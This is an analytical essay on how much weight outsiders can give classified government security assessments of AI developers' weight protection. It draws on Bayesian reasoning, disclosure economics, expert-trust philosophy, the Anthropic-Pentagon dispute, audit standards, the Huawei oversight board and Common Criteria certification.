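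External reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case found a similar gap between narrow and broad claims. They judged that its tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on the tasks used, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in real deployment. This gap existed even though the tests were public. Declassifying the agency's report would likewise not by itself make a finding of "no path found" sufficient to establish "SL4".

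Someone without a clearance cannot challenge the agency's evidence, but can ask whether "no path found in two weeks" supports "the network would stop most state-backed operations". SCSC warns that critics often challenge valid evidence when the real problem is the inference from it. The developer should publish its reasoning for that inference, which will rarely need to contain anything classified.

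### Four hard cases

Suppose a team of ten testers found nothing in two weeks. They put in 20 person-weeks, about 0.4 percent of the 5,200 available to the attackers in an SL4 claim, who have about 100 people and a year. This comparison understates what the testers can accomplish, because the developer can give them network diagrams and employee accounts that an attacker might need months to obtain, and they may not have to worry about detection. The agency also brings tools that it built over many years, but so would a hostile state, and RAND points out that one more operation costs such attackers far less than developing the tools did.

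A public statement that testers failed to reach the weights in two weeks is hard to interpret unless it also gives their starting point. If they started outside the network with no inside knowledge, their failure shows little more than that there was no easy way in. The same result is much stronger evidence of security if they started with an administrator's account and only one layer between them and the weights.

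**The team found flaws, and the developer later fixed them.** In some ways this is better evidence than a clean result. It suggests that the team was competent, because it found flaws, and that the agency was candid, because it evidently reported at least some of them. But the team found that the network failed. The claim that it is now secure depends on the repairs, which the agency has not tested unless the team came back.

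The repairs may also leave the cause of the flaws in place. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd as saying that with a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability", meaning that the problem is everything the attacker can reach rather than any particular bug. If the developer exposed too many services to its network, fixing three bugs leaves others for someone else to find. A thief may also have used one of the flaws before the agency found it, and repairs cannot undo a theft. Besides a second test, the developer therefore needs records showing that nobody copied the weights while the flaws were open.

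**The team tested one data centre out of five.** If all five hold the weights, a thief can choose the weakest. If one site is badly protected and the agency picks a site to test at random, it will miss the bad one four times out of five. If the developer picks the site, a miss may well be more likely. Thiergart and colleagues avoid this problem in their SL5 draft, where every facility on the protected network must meet all the requirements.

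The finding can still count for the other four sites if the developer shows that they match the assessed site in the ways that matter. For example, the developer might build all five networks from the same configuration files and run automatic checks for differences. It could publish most of this argument, and outsiders could look for defeaters in it. The argument is weaker for the physical and personnel rows, since the five buildings have different guards, locks and cleaning contractors.

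A configuration change a month after a security assessment does not by itself void the finding. Even RAND's SL2 benchmark requires production systems to install security updates within 21 days, so a well-run laboratory will usually have changed its configuration within a month. If any change voided a test, every test of a competent developer would soon be void.

A routine update probably leaves the network safer than when the agency tested it, but a new connection between the research cluster and the office network could create the kind of path that the testers looked for and did not find. The developer therefore needs a rule, preferably written before the test, about which changes require a new test, and some evidence that it follows the rule. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case made the general point that product tests are evidence only about the time of testing, and that a safety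 case also needs evidence about the organisation and its processes. Records of who approves network changes would be such evidence, and an ordinary auditor could check them.

### Sole support and corroboration

In the original example, the classified test is the only evidence for the network claim. Outsiders can examine whatever the developer publishes about the five premises, but they have not seen an argument that the network is secure, so they cannot look for defeaters in it. If they reject any of the premises, the network claim goes back to "needsSupport". The SL4 claim depends on all five rows of the table, so it loses its support too.

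A developer's record of no known thefts would add little to a safety argument, because a theft may have gone undetected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025, but RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years.

Suppose the developer also publishes part of its network design. The weights take up one terabyte, and at each of its five data centres a hardware device limits data leaving the weight store to 100 kilobytes a second. This limit would suit a research system better than one serving millions of customers. Copying the weights out through one site would take about 116 days, which gives the developer plenty of time to notice. Anyone can check this arithmetic, and anyone can also find a weakness in the design. A thief inside all five data centres could copy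 a different fifth of the file from each and finish in about 23 days. The developer might then lower the limit or add an alarm that monitors all five sites together.

The classified test now serves to check two assumptions behind the public calculation, that the cap works and that data has no other way out. The agency's testers are well qualified to attack both. If they tried to get round the cap and failed, their finding strengthens the public argument. If the finding expires or readers do not trust the agency, the calculation still supports the claim, though less strongly. The design may still fail to persuade everyone, since RAND's experts argued heatedly over output limits, which some considered extremely useful and others ineffective.

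Corroboration is worth most when the agency did something that the public evidence does not cover. If its staff only read the published design and agreed with it, they have added a second opinion on the same facts. The developer should also not use the agency's test to dismiss objections that the test did not address. For example, "the government tested our network" is an answer to the 23-day problem only if the testers tried taking data from several sites at once.

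An agency may also find evidence against a claim that looks sound from what is public. If the testers got round the cap, the developer knows of a defeater that its readers cannot see, and it would mislead them by leaving the public calculation unchanged. The developer may be unable to explain the problem because of secrecy, but it can still withdraw the SL4 claim or replace it with a lower one.

Sometimes a developer has to rely on secret evidence alone, because public testing does not cover techniques that only intelligence agencies know. RAND required more than one expert for the few attack methods it listed on testimony alone, and a single agency's test does not meet that standard. The developer can still limit how much of its argument depends on the secret evidence. It could divide its claim about the network into two parts. The first is that the network stops publicly known techniques,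 as published commercial tests indicate. The second is that it also stops the further techniques the agency tried. A reader who gives the classified test no weight can then reject the second part and still judge the first on its published evidence.

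## How far an unseen assessment should change an outsider's mind

A reader who neither ignores the agency's statement nor treats it as proof has to decide how much weight to give it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, turns this into arithmetic. It is simplest with odds instead of probabilities. A claim with a 20 percent chance of being true has odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. The rule is then:

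posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A reader's odds after seeing the evidence (the posterior odds) equal their odds before seeing it (the prior odds) multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Milgrom (1981) uses the same formula in *Good News and Bad News*, an economics paper on how buyers should interpret what sellers tell them. He calls evidence "neutral" if it is equally probable whatever the truth is, because it leaves every reader's belief unchanged. A bare statement that a government review took place is close to neutral.

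### A worked example

Suppose, as an invented example, that an outsider thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the developer's weights have SL4 protection. A favourable government statement would appear with probability 0.9 if they do and 0.3 if they don't. The strength of the statement as evidence depends on the ratio of these two probabilities, which is 3. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by this likelihood ratio gives odds of 3 to 4, or a probability of about 43 percent.

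The agency's statement, with a likelihood ratio of 3, raises the reader's confidence in the claim from 20 percent to about 43 percent, so the claim is still more likely false than true. Reaching 90 percent from the same start would take a likelihood ratio of 36. A reader who began at 5 percent would end at about 14 percent after the same statement, and one who began at 50 percent would end at 75 percent. Readers who agree completely about the agency can therefore still disagree about the weights because they started with different confidence.

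The 0.3 matters much more than the 0.9. If the agency never failed to recognise a secure developer, the 0.9 would become 1 and the reader's final estimate would rise from 43 percent to 45 percent. Halving the 0.3 would raise it to 60 percent. The 0.3 covers every way a favourable statement could appear about a developer that does not deserve it, and a failure of any of the five premises could produce such a statement.

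If readers doubt the people who publish a test result, better testing can raise their confidence only to a limited extent. Suppose the testers never make mistakes, but there is a 10 percent chance that officials would issue a favourable statement whatever the testers found. The likelihood ratio is then 1 divided by 0.1, or 10, so a reader who was 20 percent confident in the safety claim can reach at most 71 percent, however good the tests are.

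### Citing the best of three reviews

Now suppose that three agencies reviewed the developer independently, and the developer may cite whichever result it likes. The probability that it has at least one favourable result is 0.999 if the claim is true and 0.657 if the claim is false, since all three reviews of a false claim come out unfavourable only 34.3 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.5, so the reader should end up about 28 percent confident in the claim. The published sentence may be true and identical to the one in the first example, but it is much weaker evidence.

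If the reader could see all three results, three favourable ones would raise their confidence in the claim from 20 percent to 87 percent. Two favourable results and one unfavourable one would leave it at 24 percent, and one favourable result out of three would leave it below 2 percent. Unfavourable results have more effect because, with these numbers, they are seven times as probable if the claim is false, while favourable results are three times as probable if it is true.

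Milgrom modelled selective disclosure with a salesman who may hide facts about a product but may not lie. If the buyer has time for only a few facts, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the worst of those reported. Readers face the same problem when a developer cites only one of three secret reviews.

Milgrom's buyer knows how many facts the salesman has, but a reader of a safety case may not know how many reviews took place. If there were ten, even an insecure developer would have a 97 percent chance of at least one favourable result, and citing it should barely move the reader's estimate from 20 percent. The reviews may also share errors, for example because the same contractors did all of them. Selective citation then misleads the reader less, because each extra review adds less to the developer's chance of a favourable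 result, but three favourable results are also weaker evidence.

### What silence means

A developer may also say nothing about the result. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains why silence usually signals bad news, with the example of a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller knows the number. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". For the same reason, "at least six" must mean exactly six. The seller knows that buyers will reason this way and so discloses the true number. Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman whose buyers can detect that he is withholding something.

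The same reasoning applies when a developer is publicly known to have had one government review and is free to publish the result. It will presumably publish a favourable result and withhold an unfavourable one. Silence therefore has a probability of 0.1 if the SL4 claim is true and 0.7 if it is false, so it should lower the reader's probability that the claim is true from 20 percent to about 3 percent.

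Silence is weaker evidence of bad news when the speaker may have nothing to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would affect the share price without affecting the earnings themselves. One of his explanations is that investors do not know whether the manager has any information, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news. Investors still mark the company down, but less than if they knew the manager was hiding something. Disclosure can also have drawbacks. In a model by Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023), in *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, managers disclose only news that is favourable enough. A developer might similarly keep quiet about a mildly favourable review if it thought a statement would help attackers more than it would reassure readers.

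Secrecy rules give the developer another innocent reason for silence. If the rules bar publication of a favourable result half the time, the probability of silence is 0.55 if the claim is true and 0.85 if it is false. The reader's confidence in the claim then falls only from 20 percent to about 14 percent. A reader who thought there was an even chance that no review took place would reach the same figure. If the agency never let anyone publish anything, silence would not be evidence either way, and the reader would stay at 20 percent.

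The rules therefore help developers that failed their review and harm those that passed but may not say so. The reader gives both a 14 percent chance of being secure, instead of 3 percent for a developer known to have failed and 43 percent for one known to have passed. A published favourable statement keeps its full likelihood ratio of 3 if the rules block secure and insecure developers equally often. The ratio is lower if officials more readily release good news about insecure developers they favour.

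A developer could try to avoid the inference from silence by announcing that it passed but is not allowed to prove it. Grossman's argument covers only claims that somebody can verify, such as the weight of a diamond. He contrasts these with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world. He also thinks that if a seller could guarantee a claim but doesn't, buyers should treat the claim as if the seller had said nothing. An unsupported announcement of a secret pass is much closer to the doctor's boast. The agency could help by publishing a rule on what developers may disclose. If the rule always allowed them to publish a pass, and readers knew that a review had taken place, silence would again mean about 3 percent.

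### Relying on experts whose reasons are secret

The calculation needs estimates of how often the agency is right, and an outsider cannot get them by checking its work. People often rely on work they cannot check. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. He argues that a person can rationally believe something without having the evidence for it if they have good reasons to believe that somebody else has good reasons. Otherwise, most beliefs in a complex society would be irrational. A chain of such reliance can have several links, as when a reader relies on a developer's account of an agency's account of its testers' findings, but someone at the end must have the evidence.

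Hardwig also held that trust of this kind is not evidence for the claim itself, and so that hearing about the test does not strengthen the case for SL4. Almassi rejects this in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*. It also conflicts with the Bayesian calculation, in which a statement counts as evidence whenever it is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. Hardwig does have a point about double counting. The reader's trust depends entirely on the testers' findings, so someone who had read the findings should not count the public statement as further support.

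Secrecy also removes some of what makes it reasonable to defer to scientists. Hardwig thinks bias among experts matters less to other experts, because they can test each other's arguments and will detect it. Laypeople benefit from this checking without taking part in it. When an agency classifies a report, only people with clearances and a need to know can check it. Unlike Hardwig's layperson, a commercial penetration tester with 20 years' experience may have the training to judge the evidence and lack only permission to see it. A physicist who worked on the 99-author paper expected another group to produce a better measurement within about three years, but outsiders have no comparable way to repeat an agency's test of a private network.

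Hardwig says laypeople may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome, is lying, is covering for colleagues or is giving in to pressure.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought that people without specialist knowledge could do better than trust experts blindly. He listed five sources of evidence they can use to choose between two experts who disagree: the two experts' arguments, interests and track records, appraisals of their expertise (including formal qualifications), and agreement from other experts. Readers of a safety case often have only one expert, the agency, but the same kinds of evidence bear on how far to trust it.

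Classification hides nearly all of the arguments from outsiders. Goldman did not expect novices to follow technical reasoning, so he suggested that they watch the debate. An expert who rebuts every objection, while the rival does not, probably knows more. This advice could mislead people when one side is not allowed to answer. Suppose a critic asks whether a thief could take data from all five data centres at once. The agency may have tried this attack and failed, but if it has to answer "no comment", it would appear to lose the debate despite knowing more than the critic.

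Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Goldman calls an expert who fails this condition a "non-discriminating reflector". In the worked example, a favourable result from a second agency that ran its own equally good test should raise the reader's confidence in the SL4 claim from 43 to 69 percent. If the second agency signed the first agency's report without examining it, the reader's confidence should stay at 43 percent. If it read the report critically, and would endorse it 95 percent of the time when the claim is true and 80 percent of the time when it is false, its endorsement should raise the reader's confidence to 47 percent.

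All three kinds of second opinion could lead to the same public statement. Goldman thinks novices can often presume that scientists are at least partly independent of one another, because novices expect scientists to criticise each other's views. The presumption is weaker for agencies that exchange intelligence and may have relied on the same reports.

Secrecy hides less about testers' qualifications, because outsiders can learn something about an agency's hackers from its reputation and from former employees, though not which hackers did the test. Goldman also treats qualifications as a form of agreement, in which certifiers vouch that someone has mastered the methods they consider fundamental. If the agency trains and certifies its own testers, their certificates record only the agency's opinion of its own staff. Even excellent qualifications are mainly evidence of competence and reveal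 little about whether officials will report everything the team found.

Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence. Ordinary people in 2001 could not tell whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. If an astronomer repeatedly gets such predictions right, people who know no astronomy can infer that the astronomer is an expert.

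Security assessments rarely get a clear test. If an agency reports that a developer is secure and someone later discovers a theft, the public may learn that the agency was wrong. But a lack of known thefts is weak evidence that it was right, especially if no capable attacker has tried. The agency's earlier assessments are probably classified too, so outsiders can't compare them with what happened. Goldman argues that a correct answer is more impressive when there were many possible answers. A verdict of secure or insecure has only two possible answers, so if most developers are insecure, an agency could be right most of the time by calling all of them insecure.

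Secrecy usually hides an assessor's interests less than it hides other grounds for judging an assessment, because the public usually knows who employs the assessor and often what the employer buys or wants. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of economic analyses of new cancer drugs. Of the analyses funded by nonprofit organisations, 38 percent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. The companies may have chosen to fund analyses of better drugs, so the gap may not all be bias, but a reader would be unwise to ignore it.

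A favourable statement from an agency that passes almost everyone provides very little evidence. If one developer in five deserved an SL4 rating and the agency gave favourable statements to 95 percent of them all, the likelihood ratio for a favourable statement would be at most 1.07, even if the agency never failed a developer that deserved to pass.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that judging the reliability of conflicting experts will not reliably lead a novice to a better-justified belief. In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero (2016) asks what people should do when they have no good reason to trust an expert's sincerity, or when every available expert may be biased, and suspects that people are often in this position. Readers of a government security assessment often are too, because the government may have several interests at once.

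### When the assessor has a stake in the result

A government may buy the developer's models, promote its national AI industry, compete with the developer over how people use the models, and assess the developer's security. These roles can bias its statements in opposite directions. The table shows three invented assessors and a reader who starts at 20 percent.

| Assessor | Chance of a favourable statement if SL4 is met | Chance if it is not | Reader's belief after a favourable statement | After an unfavourable one |
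|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no stake | 0.9 | 0.3 | 43% | 3% |
| Wants the developer to succeed | 0.98 | 0.6 | 29% | 1% |
| Is in a dispute with the developer | 0.6 | 0.1 | 60% | 10% |

Praise is stronger evidence when it comes from an opponent than when it comes from a promoter, and the reverse is true of criticism. A reader who thinks the assessor is equally likely to be either should end at a probability of about 36 percent after a favourable statement.

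The American government's dispute with Anthropic shows how hard these roles can be to separate. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises a court filing in which the company says the Pentagon began using its model Claude in March 2025 and six months later insisted on having it for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, which stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that officials typically reserve this label for companies from countries the United States regards as adversaries. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing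 of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports Anthropic's claim that the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business. It also describes the administration as favouring a pro-growth approach to AI, so the same government was promoting the industry while excluding one of its leading companies from defence work.

On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld one of the designations by two votes to one. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority reasoned that restrictions Anthropic had trained into Claude had stopped it from doing some tasks that government users requested. The majority found that the Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a critical defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote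 the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries and did not have in mind an American company openly building safety restrictions into its products.

The D.C. Circuit majority did not require hostile intent. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) concludes that the government could now use the law against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. In this ruling, "national security risk" means that the supplier might limit what the government can do with the model. The finding does not address whether a thief could copy the weights, so it is roughly neutral evidence for an SL4 claim, though a reader who saw only the label could easily mistake it for a failed security review.

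The dispute matters more for interpreting a future assessment, because the NSA is part of the department that blacklisted Anthropic. If the NSA reported that Anthropic's weights were well protected, the dispute would make the report more credible. If it reported that they were poorly protected, readers would have to consider whether the department was looking for further grounds to exclude the company.

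Outsiders have to judge the released statement, and senior officials may decide which findings it includes. They can do this even though the agency's testers may have no part in the dispute and a department that depends on AI has good reason to want accurate findings for its own private use.

Outsiders may not be able to establish the government's motive even when there is a public lawsuit about it. In August, a federal court in California had found that the other designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements on AI policy. The Washington majority rejected the retaliation claim and held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. The cases concerned different laws but arose from the same dispute, and the judges disagreed about why the government acted even though they had seen far more evidence than most readers will.

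During the litigation, the government abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court still found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Anthropic could contest officials' technical claims in court, but a developer may not see the finding of a classified review, and may be unable to dispute it publicly if it does.

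Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the administration urged the court on November 18 to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). If the two sides instead settled and the Pentagon soon afterwards praised Anthropic's security, readers would have to consider that the praise might have been part of the deal.

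## Attestation letters

An attestation letter is a short signed public statement in which an assessor describes what it examined and what it concluded, without releasing the underlying findings. In the SL4 example, a letter would give readers a page in the agency's own words, where they now have only the developer's one sentence about the classified test. That would largely settle whether the agency's conclusions were relayed faithfully. The agency could also settle most questions of scope and currency by naming the systems it tested and giving the statement an end date. A letter gives much less evidence of the agency's competence and candour, which readers still have to take largely on trust.

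Developers may soon publish more such letters. The White House accord of September 29, 2026 calls on them to have outside auditors or evaluators check their safeguards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to do these reviews or what independence requires, so two developers could keep the same promise with reviews of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells assessments and might gain from stricter rules, but anyone can check whether the accord contains these definitions.

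### How auditors grade their conclusions

Shareholders have long relied on auditors' letters about company accounts they cannot inspect. ISAE 3000 is the main international standard for letters about subjects other than past financial accounts, such as carbon emissions or computer security. It separates how much work the assessor did from what the assessor concluded.

An assessor who gives "reasonable assurance" has gathered enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low. This assurance is high but not a guarantee, and the assessor states the conclusion positively, for example that the controls were effective. An assessor who gives "limited assurance" has done less checking, accepts a higher risk of error, and says only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the controls were ineffective. Under American attestation standards, the first kind of work is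 an examination and the second is a review. The standards also allow "agreed-upon procedures", in which the assessor lists the steps taken and the results but gives no overall opinion.

At either level of assurance, the assessor can reach any of four conclusions. The wording in the table is invented.

| Conclusion | When an assessor gives it | Example for the developer's network controls |
|---|---|---|
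| Unmodified | The assessor found no material problem | "The controls were effective in all material respects." |
| Qualified | A problem or a gap in the evidence is material but confined to one part | "Except at one data centre, the controls were effective." |
| Adverse | The problems are material and widespread | "The controls were not effective." |
| Disclaimer | The assessor could not get enough evidence, and the gap could matter widely | "We could not examine the access logs and express no conclusion." |

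A favourable conclusion given with "limited assurance" in this sense is therefore weaker evidence, although the limited level does not itself count against the developer. In the earlier example, a favourable statement raised the reader's confidence from 20 to 43 percent. If lighter checks let 60 percent of insecure developers through instead of 30 percent, the same statement would raise it only to 27 percent.

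Auditors also need criteria that different assessors could apply with similar results. RAND's definition of SL4 is too loose for this because it relies on words like "likely" and "most". An auditor could more easily check a developer against RAND's list of SL4 measures, and might give reasonable assurance that the four required layers of security exist and operate, but not that they would keep spies out. A penetration test fits the "agreed-upon procedures" format best, because the testers can report what they tried and how far they got without giving an opinion on the whole system.

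### A specimen letter

A useful letter on weight security would cover the system and sites, the dates, the attacker assumed, the effort, the testers' starting access, the standard applied, the conclusion, unresolved findings by severity, an expiry date and who may correct misuse. In the SL4 example, the agency might write:

> **Statement on a network test of Model A**
>
> Ten of our staff tested the network around the weights of Model A from 1 to 12 March 2027. They tested two of the five data centres that hold the weights. We chose the two sites. We did not test the other three, or any defences against physical entry, bribery, tampered supplies or attacks on chips.
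>
> We assumed an attacker of the fourth class in RAND's 2024 report. The testers started with network diagrams and an ordinary employee's account. They followed our classified test procedure, which counts copying any part of the weights as success.
>
> The testers found no path to the weights. This covers every technique they tried, including those we cannot describe. It is a report of one test and not an opinion on whether Model A has SL4 protection. Our classified report contains no less favourable conclusion.
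>
> On 12 March the developer had not yet resolved one high-severity and three medium-severity findings. There were no critical findings.
>
> We have reviewed this developer's security twice since January 2026 and published a statement each time.
>
> This statement expires on 12 September 2027, or sooner if the developer connects the research cluster to another network. The developer may quote it only in full. We may publicly correct anyone who misdescribes it.
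>
> *Signed by the agency's director of cybersecurity*

Outsiders could work out from this page that if one of the five data centres were badly protected, the agency's random choice of two would have had only a 40 percent chance of including it. They could also ask why the testers did not reach the weights despite finding a high-severity flaw. Another layer of security may have stopped them, in which case the developer should explain in its safety case how much now depends on that layer.

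The right to correct misuse matters because, as Desai warns, readers may mistake a narrow finding for a broad endorsement. If the developer announced that the government had certified Model A at SL4, the agency could respond by citing its own published words, without declassifying anything.

### The Huawei Oversight Board

The closest precedent in cybersecurity comes from Britain. Huawei, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker, won a large contract to upgrade BT's network in the mid-2000s and later supplied most of the big British operators. In 2010 it agreed with the government on safeguards against any risk to national security. The main one was a laboratory in Banbury, Oxfordshire, the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), whose staff searched Huawei's products for security flaws.

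Huawei owned the laboratory, paid for it and employed the staff. But the staff needed the same clearance as British intelligence officers, and the laboratory's main obligation was to meet the requirements of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015*, the laboratory's managing director had spent 40 years at GCHQ before joining Huawei.

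Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee argued in 2013 that a "self-policing arrangement" was highly unlikely to provide the necessary assurance, or to be seen to provide it, and wanted GCHQ to employ the staff, as reported in Information Age's *MPs unconvinced by Huawei's cyber security unit, "the Cell"*. The National Security Adviser, Kim Darroch, disagreed in the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). He argued that the staff could see the company's code and talk to its engineers because they were Huawei employees, whereas outsiders would face non-disclosure agreements between Huawei and hundreds of suppliers. He proposed closer supervision instead, with GCHQ leading the appointment of senior staff and a new Oversight Board reviewing the laboratory every year.

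GCHQ's head of cybersecurity chaired the board and later also headed the agency's new public-facing arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). A Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from Huawei, government departments, BT and Vodafone. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ could make the final decision if members disagreed. GCHQ, and later the NCSC, judged the laboratory's technical competence. Each year, security-cleared auditors from Ernst & Young checked the laboratory's independence from Huawei's headquarters, following the ISAE 3000 standard.

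#### From "sufficiently mitigated" to "limited assurance"

In its first report, the board concluded that the laboratory had fulfilled its obligations to provide assurance that any risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". Taken literally, this is a verdict on the laboratory's work, but many readers would misread it as a verdict on Huawei's equipment. They had little other information to judge by because, as The Register (2015) noted, the report did not go into what technology or threats the laboratory investigated. The board used the same wording in its *annual report 2017*.

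In its *Annual Report 2018*, the board judged the laboratory's work separately from the risks. It found that the laboratory had again done its job and had world-class expertise, but the board could now provide "only limited assurance" that the risks had been sufficiently mitigated.

One reason was that nobody could show that the laboratory had examined the software British networks were running. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a build process turns it into a binary, which a machine can run. The laboratory studied Huawei's source code, while the operators installed binaries that Huawei had built in China. To show that the two matched, the laboratory had to build an equivalent binary from the source code, but Huawei's build process did not reliably produce the same result twice. Huawei's headquarters had also been sending the laboratory only a subset of the source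 code in its repositories. When it sent the code for every product again in 2017, all the new packages contained more code, so earlier evaluations had apparently covered incomplete versions. The scope was inadequate even though the evaluators had clearances, skill and the company's cooperation.

The board was also worried about the security-critical software from other companies in Huawei's products. This software would go out of long-term support in 2020, often well before the products reached the end of their planned lives. A favourable evaluation of such a product could soon be out of date.

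According to the 2018 report, the board had already described the source code problems in the 2017 report, along with the limit they placed on its assurance. The headline conclusion in 2017 was still favourable, so someone who read only that conclusion, which is roughly what a short letter contains, would have learned about the problems a year late.

In an auditor's terms, the board's "limited assurance" was closer to a qualified conclusion, and the untraceable code might even have justified a disclaimer. The phrase did not have its ISAE 3000 meaning, which implies lighter work, since the laboratory completed 27 product evaluations in 2017 and 39 in 2018. The same series of reports also uses the auditors' vocabulary. In the *Annual Report 2021*, Ernst & Young concluded that the laboratory's controls provided "reasonable assurance" of its independence from Huawei's headquarters, not of the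 security of Huawei's equipment. An agency that uses either phrase in a letter on weight security should define it there.

#### What the board published and what stayed secret

The board published more as its conclusions got worse. It explained in its *Annual Report 2019* that it had to include technical detail to justify the lower assurance and to help operators without a seat on the board understand their risks. It described disorderly build machines and basic types of flaw, such as default passwords. It also reported the NCSC's view that the defects did not result from Chinese state interference. Outsiders could examine and dispute much of this. They would have needed the same detail to check the favourable reports, where a mistaken conclusion would have given them false comfort.

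The board's reports did not list individual flaws. The laboratory told operators about several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in 2018, but the board published only the approximate number. According to the *Annual Report 2020*, the laboratory normally informed the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw was of national significance, the laboratory could delay giving Huawei the full details while British organisations protected themselves, as it did in 2019. The full audit reports and GCHQ's reviews of the laboratory's competence were also confidential.

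However, the board stated in 2015 and each year from 2018 to 2021 that it had not needed a confidential annex and that the published report was its full analysis. Readers therefore had the board's word that there was no separate secret verdict. The specimen letter's sentence about the classified report serves the same purpose.

The board's unfavourable conclusion in 2018 makes its earlier favourable ones more credible, because it shows that the board was willing to give bad news. Huawei's representatives agreed to every report, even the unfavourable ones, though GCHQ could have overruled Huawei. The NCSC was in a weaker position to judge the arrangement itself, because it helped to run it. It wrote in 2019 and 2020 that finding so many problems was a sign that the model was working properly. That is plausible, but if the laboratory had found few problems, the NCSC could have called that a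 success too.

In 2021 the board dropped the phrase "limited assurance" from its conclusions. It reported that Huawei had fixed many specific problems but that the overall quality of its software had not improved, and that the NCSC expected to provide "improved technical assurance" if a new telecoms security law worked as intended. Readers could not tell whether the board had raised its grade or stopped giving one. Auditors avoid this ambiguity by choosing from a fixed set of conclusions, and an agency that issues letters regularly should do the same.

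The precedent is a limited model for AI. HCSEC tested products, not a company's defences against theft. It was also a permanent institution, whose 39 staff could put in roughly 1,800 person-weeks a year, about 90 times the effort behind the specimen letter. Even so, for several years they could not tell whether they were examining the right code.

### Common Criteria certificates

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. The vendor writes a "security target", a document that sets out what the product should protect, against which threats and under which assumptions. A licensed private laboratory, usually paid by the vendor, does most of the work by testing the product against that document. A government body, such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, checks the laboratory's work and issues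 the certificate.

It also publishes a certification report that identifies the exact version, the configuration and the assumptions, while the laboratory's detailed technical report stays confidential. Evaluators rate the strength of the attacker by adding up points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment an attack would need. The scale runs from "basic" to "high" and has much the same purpose as RAND's classes of attacker.

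A certificate can mislead people who know only its level. In 2002 Windows 2000 received a certificate at the fourth of seven levels of evaluation rigour, but the requirements behind it assumed a well-managed community of non-hostile users, which is not a safe assumption on the internet. Anyone could find this assumption in the public documents, but people who had only heard "level four" would probably have missed it. People who see only "SL4" in a headline could be misled in the same way.

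Certified products can also have serious flaws. In 2017 researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that some certified security chips made by Infineon generated weak encryption keys. About 750,000 Estonian identity cards contained the affected chips. The researchers found the flaw by studying keys the chips had produced, without seeing the confidential design. Outsiders have no such output to study from an AI developer's network, so a mistake in a letter about it could go unnoticed for longer.

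A certificate for one version of a chip applies to every chip of that version, but a developer's network is unique and changes constantly, so a certificate for it would need frequent renewal. The division of labour would be easier to copy. A commercial laboratory with cleared staff could do the test, and the agency could check the work and sign. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) outlines an industry-run version for AI developers, with third-party audits, committee review and a public registry of certificates. A registry would let readers check whether the issuer has suspended or withdrawn a certificate that a developer still cites.

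### Why an agency might refuse to sign

An agency may fear liability. Darroch's review warned of commercial risk, and even liabilities for the taxpayer, if GCHQ put itself between Huawei and the British telecoms market. Investors or customers who relied on a letter would blame the agency after a theft and might try to sue it. Common Criteria certificates deal with this by stating that they are neither an endorsement nor a warranty. An agency could use the same words, though they would protect it less from public criticism than from lawsuits.

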